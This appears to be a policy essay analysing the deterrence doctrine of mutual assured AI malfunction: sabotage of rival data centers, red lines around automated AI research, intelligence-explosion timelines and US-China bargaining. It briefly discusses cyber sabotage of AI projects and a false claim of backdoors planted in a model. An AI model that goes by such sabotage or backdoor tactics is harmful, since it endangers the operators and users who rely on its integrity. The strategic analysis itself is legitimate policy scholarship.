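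However, Wildeford and Delaney mostly worry that governments will do too little. Firing missiles at a data center would be an extreme response to training AI, which is a normal commercial activity. Chinese leaders might not recognize a bid in time, and American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

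This objection is hard to reconcile with the concern about a hair trigger, because a government that can hardly bring itself to attack is unlikely to attack over a false alarm. Mazarr makes both complaints, describing the threat of sabotage as not credible and the doctrine as "profoundly destabilizing". Both can be true if governments change their minds suddenly. Officials might ignore AI for years and then panic after one alarming intelligence report. The leader would then see no threat while deciding whether to bid, but would be attacked anyway. The middle band of the original worked example had the same result for a different reason.

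### Whether the doctrine adds to the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja's general answer, in AI Frontiers, is that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and not from MAIM. That is about half right. In the worked example, the race determines how much the rival fears losing and, largely, how suspicious it is. But a government sets p when it decides how vulnerable to stay. If it keeps p at 0.9 when it could lower it to 0.5, its own choice has made a strike on its innocent projects easier to justify.

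Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that hardening would increase suspicion, particularly if it involved hiding what a project was doing. That is plausible, and it suggests that states that leave their data centers open to attack should also open them to inspection. If a state left its data centers undefended but kept their work secret, rivals could easily attack them but would have trouble understanding what the state was doing. That arrangement seems the most likely to produce the hair trigger that Mazarr and his colleagues describe. It is also fairly close to current practice, since the most advanced AI companies say little about their research and have no defenses against missiles.

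Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They point out that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior, and that tax law, which mostly avoids such words, is particularly fragile. Delaney notes that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew it would never be punished.

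Vague limits work well when people can easily stay away from them. A Russian pilot who is unsure of the limit can turn around, and a company that is unsure whether its conduct is reasonable can usually choose something safer. An AI developer moves closer to the limit by doing its ordinary work, and it can't stay well back without falling behind its competitors. The law also has courts to decide what "reasonable" meant in a particular case and order compensation for mistakes, whereas a government that bombed the wrong data center would have ruled on a dispute in which it was a party.

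The remaining defense is that governments would start with the mildest sabotage, as a warning, rather than with bombs. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time for negotiations. One particularly easy option he mentions is for China to claim that it has planted hidden malicious code in an American model. Even if the claim were false, the American armed forces would hesitate to rely on the model until engineers had checked it.

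Starting small makes each mistake less harmful but probably makes mistakes more common. Suppose a covert cyberattack lowers the rival's payoff by only 5 and has a 30% chance of stopping a bid. The attack is worth trying once the rival's suspicion reaches 21%, which would take only one alarm in the false-alarm example. If the attack lowered the payoff by 20 and had the same chance of success, it would take three alarms. A leader that kept its word might therefore face frequent minor sabotage instead of an occasional missile strike. Most governments would prefer this, provided that they recognized the sabotage as a warning and didn't respond with something worse. The United States and China already tolerate a good deal of hostile activity from each other in their networks.

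### The research loop as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose only one specific red line, the automated research loop. They count "fully autonomous" research as crossing it, but not the AI-assisted research that companies already do. When they wrote in 2025, the gap between assistance and full autonomy looked fairly wide.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic had not crossed the line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it. But a quarter of its research had moved some way toward that line in six months, without any single event that a foreign government could have treated as the start of a bid.

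Two measurements can't establish a trend, and different assumptions give very different dates. If Claude's share kept growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If the share followed such a curve through the same two points, it would pass 90% by February 2027. A rival that fully trusted Anthropic's figures could still be wrong by a year when planning its response.

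There is still a good reason to put the line near full automation. Suppose AI did its share of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. If AI did 26% of the work, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. Real research isn't this simple, partly because experiments need computing time no matter how quickly anyone designs them. But the calculation shows why a company that is half automated may be much less threatening than one that has removed the last few human bottlenecks.

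The same arithmetic makes the line hard to use. A rival that attacked at 26% would be starting a conflict over a modest increase in speed, but by 99% the leader's research would already be moving extremely fast. No percentage in between stands out as more dangerous than the next.

The leader could also avoid the line on a technicality. If the forbidden act is fully autonomous research, a company can have one employee approve each step, even if that person only clicks a button. A rival could hardly judge from outside whether the supervision was real. And once a government threatened to attack at a certain level of automation, every company would have a reason to report a lower number. Anthropic's estimate is useful partly because nobody has yet threatened an attack over it.

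A rival should probably respond to rising automation in stages. At the level Anthropic reported for August, it should ask for information about how much Anthropic's models do unsupervised. If the automated share keeps rising and the leader refuses to let anyone check, the refusal is better evidence of a bid for dominance than the percentage is. Threats of serious sabotage make more sense at that point. This approach is close to the MAIM proposal, but it depends much more on inspections than on the red line.

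### Delaney's odds

Delaney estimates probabilities for the wider argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three are true.

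The 25% is his estimate of the chance that threats and attacks of this kind will slow AI development by at least six months. It is not the chance of war, and it doesn't compare exposed projects with hardened ones. His definition of the second step also requires attacks that cause a delay. If the threat deterred the United States from ever making a bid, and China never attacked, MAIM would have worked perfectly without meeting that condition.

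His figures also imply about a 17% chance, which he doesn't calculate, that China delays American AI by force and the United States keeps going or escalates. China attacks in 42% of cases (70% times 60%), and the United States refuses to back down in 40% of those. The 40% follows from his estimate of a 60% chance of American restraint after an attack, which he bases on general considerations such as the American public's wish to avoid nuclear war.

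The total is sensitive to small changes in the three estimates. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give 15%, and raising each by ten points would give 39%. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent but acknowledges that they affect each other, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce American resistance. Hardening would also change his numbers, because a six-month delay would be harder to cause and American leaders whose projects could survive an attack would have less reason to back down.

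### Who would attack first

Models and exercises provide some further evidence, though none of it comes from governments facing the real decision. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. When the two play only once, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

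Rivals who expect to meet again can do better, because each can punish the other later. Suppose each gets 3 per period when both leave the other's projects alone, 1 when both commit sabotage, and 5 for committing sabotage while the other does not. If one act of sabotage would end cooperation permanently, both will hold back as long as they give the next period at least half the weight of the present one. This is the usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma, but it works badly against a bid for dominance, because a state that expects to win outright doesn't have to worry about punishment in the next period.

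Exercises suggest that beliefs about AI strongly affect how people respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give officials a chance to question the evidence. A government that bypassed them when it was most afraid would be more likely to act on a false alarm.

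Players in the strategy game Intelligence Rising sometimes go further. They usually form four teams, some representing governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying extremely powerful AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so they are probably more willing to attack than a real government would be.

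*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. It found that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also concludes that preventive attacks are generally unlikely. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, it adds that the danger is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting benefit to whoever gets it first.

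Delaney lists making China more aware of the dangers of racing as one of the policies that would support MAIM, because a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't threaten anyone over it. But the same warnings could convince leaders in both countries that AGI is worth a war.

If Burdette and Demelash are right about who is more likely to attack, the worked example also has the wrong attacker, because it is about whether the follower will strike the leader. Under mutual exposure, the follower's data centers are open to attack too, and a leader that has just built AGI would have a strong motive to destroy them before the follower caught up.

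## Whether exposure still binds when one side pulls ahead

A state gains most from breaking a promise of restraint when an overwhelming lead is within reach. To restrain the leader, exposure has to work at that point, when the leader's AI is improving quickly and its rival may be struggling to keep up.

### The timing condition

Exposure binds the leader only if its rival has time to notice a bid for dominance, decide what to do and carry out an attack. The attack must come before the leader restores its defenses or has progressed too far for an attack to stop it.

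Suppose the rival needs two months to respond and the leader's bid takes six. Burying the leader's main computing site would take four years on an optimistic estimate, and repairing a software flaw would take a week. The leader can't bury its site before the rival attacks, so the threat of missiles still deters it. But it can repair its software long before then, so a promise to leave the flaws open doesn't restrain it. Now suppose the bid takes only three weeks. Neither kind of exposure binds, because the bid succeeds more than a month before the rival is ready to attack, even though the site is still above ground and undefended. A notice period like the ABM Treaty's six months wouldn't help, because a government planning a three-week bid would have no reason to give notice.

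The rival could respond faster by choosing targets and approving an attack in advance, but it would have to act on weaker evidence. In the earlier false-alarm example, a rival that acted on one alarm attacked 10% of innocent projects, and one that waited for two in a row attacked 1%. If its reviews are a month apart, waiting for the second alarm raises its response time from two months to three. That is soon enough to stop a six-month bid but not a ten-week one, so to stop the shorter bid the rival would have to act on one alarm. As bids get shorter, exposure therefore first becomes more dangerous for an honest leader, because the rival can't wait for a second alarm, and only later stops working against a dishonest one.

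### How long a bid would take

Hendrycks and Khoja, in AI Frontiers, cite projections that an automated research loop would need months or years to produce superintelligence. They attribute a figure of "days to weeks" to David Abecassis. He gives no number in his essay for MIRI, but mentions that some people think a loop could run too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Mazarr doubts there will be a single dash because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven.

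*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate of whether automating AI research would speed up progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a co-author. The calculation depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, better AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress fades. The paper uses central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, taken from three areas of AI research.

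The calculation starts when AI does all of a company's AI research. The company's software quality, roughly how capable and efficient its AI is, first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

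If those nine doublings made up a bid, a rival that needed two months to respond would have to notice it by about month 15. The first two doublings take nearly eight months and the last three take about two, so a delay of a few weeks matters little early on, but a similar delay near the end could leave the rival too little time to respond.

The same figures show how a small lead could grow. Suppose the follower automates its research four months after the leader and then improves along the same path. When the follower starts, the leader's software is less than twice as good as the follower's. By the time the leader finishes its ninth doubling, its software is more than 20 times as good, though the follower is still only four months behind.

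These numbers are uncertain, and in two of the three research areas the plausible range for r extends below 1. The calculation also assumes that shortages of data and computing power don't slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to that used in the largest training runs, better software alone probably can't produce an explosion.

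Taken literally, the calculation also implies that progress becomes infinitely fast less than two months after the ninth doubling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that this is unrealistic because AI improves in rounds, and each round takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If that time can't shrink toward zero, progress can become extremely fast but not infinitely fast.

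Training time is a reason to doubt the three-week bid. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so a bid that needed two new models in sequence could take six months or more. A company could move faster by training an existing model further or giving it better tools. Ord expects gains from better tools to run out quickly if the model stays the same, and nobody knows how much the other shortcuts could achieve. More efficient training could also shorten the time needed for each new model. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times. A rival government would want the same information to help estimate how quickly a bid could succeed.

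The AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI progress, gives a wide range for how soon superintelligence would follow AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland estimated a 30% chance that it would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) accounted for the time needed to retrain models, which lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress. Many of the model's inputs are guesses. AI researchers remain divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

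Under most of these estimates, a rival would have two months to respond, but only if it noticed the bid early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how progress could speed up inside laboratories before it affected the economy, leaving little for outsiders to observe. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether an explosion has begun.

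In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race could be safer. If each monthly review had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 92% over two years, compared with 27% over three months. But a rival in the shorter race would have less time to check whether an alarm was real. In the same collection, Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety.

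Governments could also agree to make bids slower. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's Plan A, summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would ban rapid, AI-driven intelligence explosions through a verified agreement, and superintelligence would then arrive around 2040. The plan would also make research at frontier training sites public, so a rival would be more likely to notice a violation early.

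### When the leader can block the attack

Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could prevent the attack, which would give it a "veto power" over MAIM. If he is right, the rival has to act before the leader can defend itself, which may be well before the leader can dominate anyone. In the example, if the leader's AI could stop an attack one month into a six-month bid, a rival that needed two months to act would be too late.

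The leading state could probably block cyberattacks sooner than missile strikes. Its AI could start finding and repairing software flaws immediately, but a better interceptor designed by AI would still need factories, tests and crews. A large data center above ground might therefore stay open to missiles for some time after its networks had become secure, leaving the rival with only its most dangerous option. Even missiles would be of little use once the leader had copied a finished model to sites the rival couldn't find.

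Mazarr's argument fits a sudden leap better than the gradual progress he expects. If progress is gradual, the leader's defenses should improve gradually too, and the rival may see its chances of stopping a bid shrink. That gives the rival both time to negotiate and the usual motive for preventive war.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

All of this matters less if a large lead in AI would not let one state dominate another. Fearon doubts that it would, and not only because destroying every enemy missile would be difficult. He writes that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

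Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it fairly safe from invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. Fearon therefore expects that even enormous economic growth from AI would give a country little power to conquer a nuclear-armed opponent.

He also doubts that a perfect missile defense would change this, because a desperate government could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, such as smuggling them into the enemy's country in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move some of theirs to large lakes, where antisubmarine forces couldn't reach them. These measures might preserve deterrence, but smuggled bombs would make accidents and crises much more dangerous.

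Such countermeasures might not arrive in time. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast other states adapt. He is also skeptical that AI will overturn deterrence, but he worries about advances that rivals can't see. Other states would probably notice if a country covered the ocean floor with sensors, but they might not notice if it used AI to find missile launchers in satellite images it already had.

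An OpenAI paper on international security describes a hypothetical in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, that would amount to a century of progress at the old pace. For Fearon's argument to hold in that case, countermeasures would have to keep up, and governments would have to put them in place before they knew exactly what they faced.

A lead could also be valuable without being decisive. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the loser of the AI race could still defend its own territory but would do worse in proxy wars and regional disputes. They expect that if deterrence began to fail, threatened states would take desperate measures, such as setting up systems that launch nuclear weapons automatically unless someone keeps stopping them.

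If Fearon is right, exposure restrains the leader less. In the worked example, the rival lost 80 from a successful bid and 20 from attacking. If nuclear weapons cut its loss from a successful bid to 20, the rival would never gain by attacking, even if it was certain to destroy the site. Exposure would then no longer restrain the leader, though the rival would also have less to fear from the bid. If the loss were 40, perhaps because the rival expected to lose influence over its neighbors but not its independence, it would attack when the chance of success was above one half.

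### Unequal hostages

The example so far covers only the leader's promise, but the leader will also want a guarantee that its rival will keep its own promise not to sabotage a project that stays within the agreed limits. Two states with similar AI industries could give each other such guarantees by leaving their projects exposed, but the real contenders are far from equal.

Russia has little frontier AI to expose. It could sabotage American projects without risking comparable projects of its own, so the United States would have to threaten something else to deter it. The AI Futures Project guesses that China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese models are about four months behind the leading American ones on one combined measure of ability, though the group suspects the real gap is larger.

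Chinese developers also depend on computing resources that the United States can take away without sabotage. Many of their best chips are foreign, and they do some of their computing in overseas data centers. The United States has required licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a November 2026 rule also restricts Chinese developers' access to such chips in overseas data centers.

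Washington can slow some Chinese projects by refusing export licenses for chips, while Beijing would have to break into or attack an American data center to slow a project there. A formal Chinese promise to leave its AI infrastructure open to attack would therefore add less to American leverage than the same promise from Washington would add to China's. The export restrictions may also weaken American leverage over time, because they give China a strong reason to make its own chips and keep its computing at home. If they widen the American lead in the meantime, China will have more reason to fear an American bid for dominance.

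However, each hostage only has to be worth more than its owner would gain by breaking its promise, so the two don't have to be equally valuable. In the earlier example, a rival that sabotaged a restrained leader's project had a 70% chance of gaining 30 and would lose 20 whether or not it succeeded, so its expected gain was only 1. A small Chinese AI industry could easily be worth more than that. But if China were so far behind that wrecking the project was worth 80, its expected gain would be 36. As the leader pulls away, the follower's hostage is less likely to be enough, because the follower has more to gain from sabotage and may have less of its own to lose.

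### What the leader receives in return

Under mutual exposure, the leader gives up more than its rival because it has the better chance of winning. It might still accept exposure if hardening its infrastructure would provoke an attack, as digging shelters did in the worked example. If it could harden unnoticed, it would need some other reason to stay exposed.

Uncertainty about who will lead could give both states a reason to accept mutual exposure. Suppose they must choose between exposure and an unrestrained race before they know who will be ahead. Under exposure, the eventual leader gets 40 and the follower gets 0. In the race, the leader gets 100 and the follower loses 80. A state with an even chance of leading can expect 20 from exposure and 10 from the race, so it prefers exposure. If it thinks its chance of leading is above about 57%, it prefers the race.

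According to Mazarr, American officials and AI leaders believe they are ahead and can stay there. If so, the best time for this bargain may have passed, unless Washington becomes less confident or more worried about losing control of its own AI. China could offer to accept inspections or to help keep dangerous biological tools from terrorists. Either would be useful to the United States, but small compared with what American leaders might expect from winning the race.

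### Promises about companies the state does not own

An American promise would also have to bind companies. The president can tell the armed forces not to put interceptors around a data center, but private owners decide where to build, how to divide a training run and when to patch their software. If one of them moved its research to a protected site, Beijing might conclude that Washington had broken its promise. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt Washington's ability to control AGI developed by a private laboratory. He describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled, which might make it easier for Beijing to carry out a promise but wouldn't necessarily make that promise more credible.

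Washington may not want to restrain its companies either. Abecassis points out that a government might let them continue toward superintelligence for fear that any interference would spoil its chance of winning. Beijing would find it hard to distinguish this from a deliberate national bid.

Congress could make the promise binding by law, and the government could attach conditions to construction permits and public contracts. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They think companies would join to sell to governments at higher prices, avoid losing valuable markets and get public help with the cost of compliance. The same incentives might persuade companies to keep their largest training sites declared and above ground. These incentives would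 work less well on a company that expected superintelligence to be worth more than all its government contracts.

A government also has to know what its companies are doing. Chan and colleagues found that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. They suggest standard reports to governments and independent auditors, and possibly auditors who work inside the companies. Washington would need to discover and stop a company's bid before Beijing had to commit to an attack. If that took longer than two months, Beijing would have to decide whether to attack without knowing whether the American government had broken its promise or lost track of a company.
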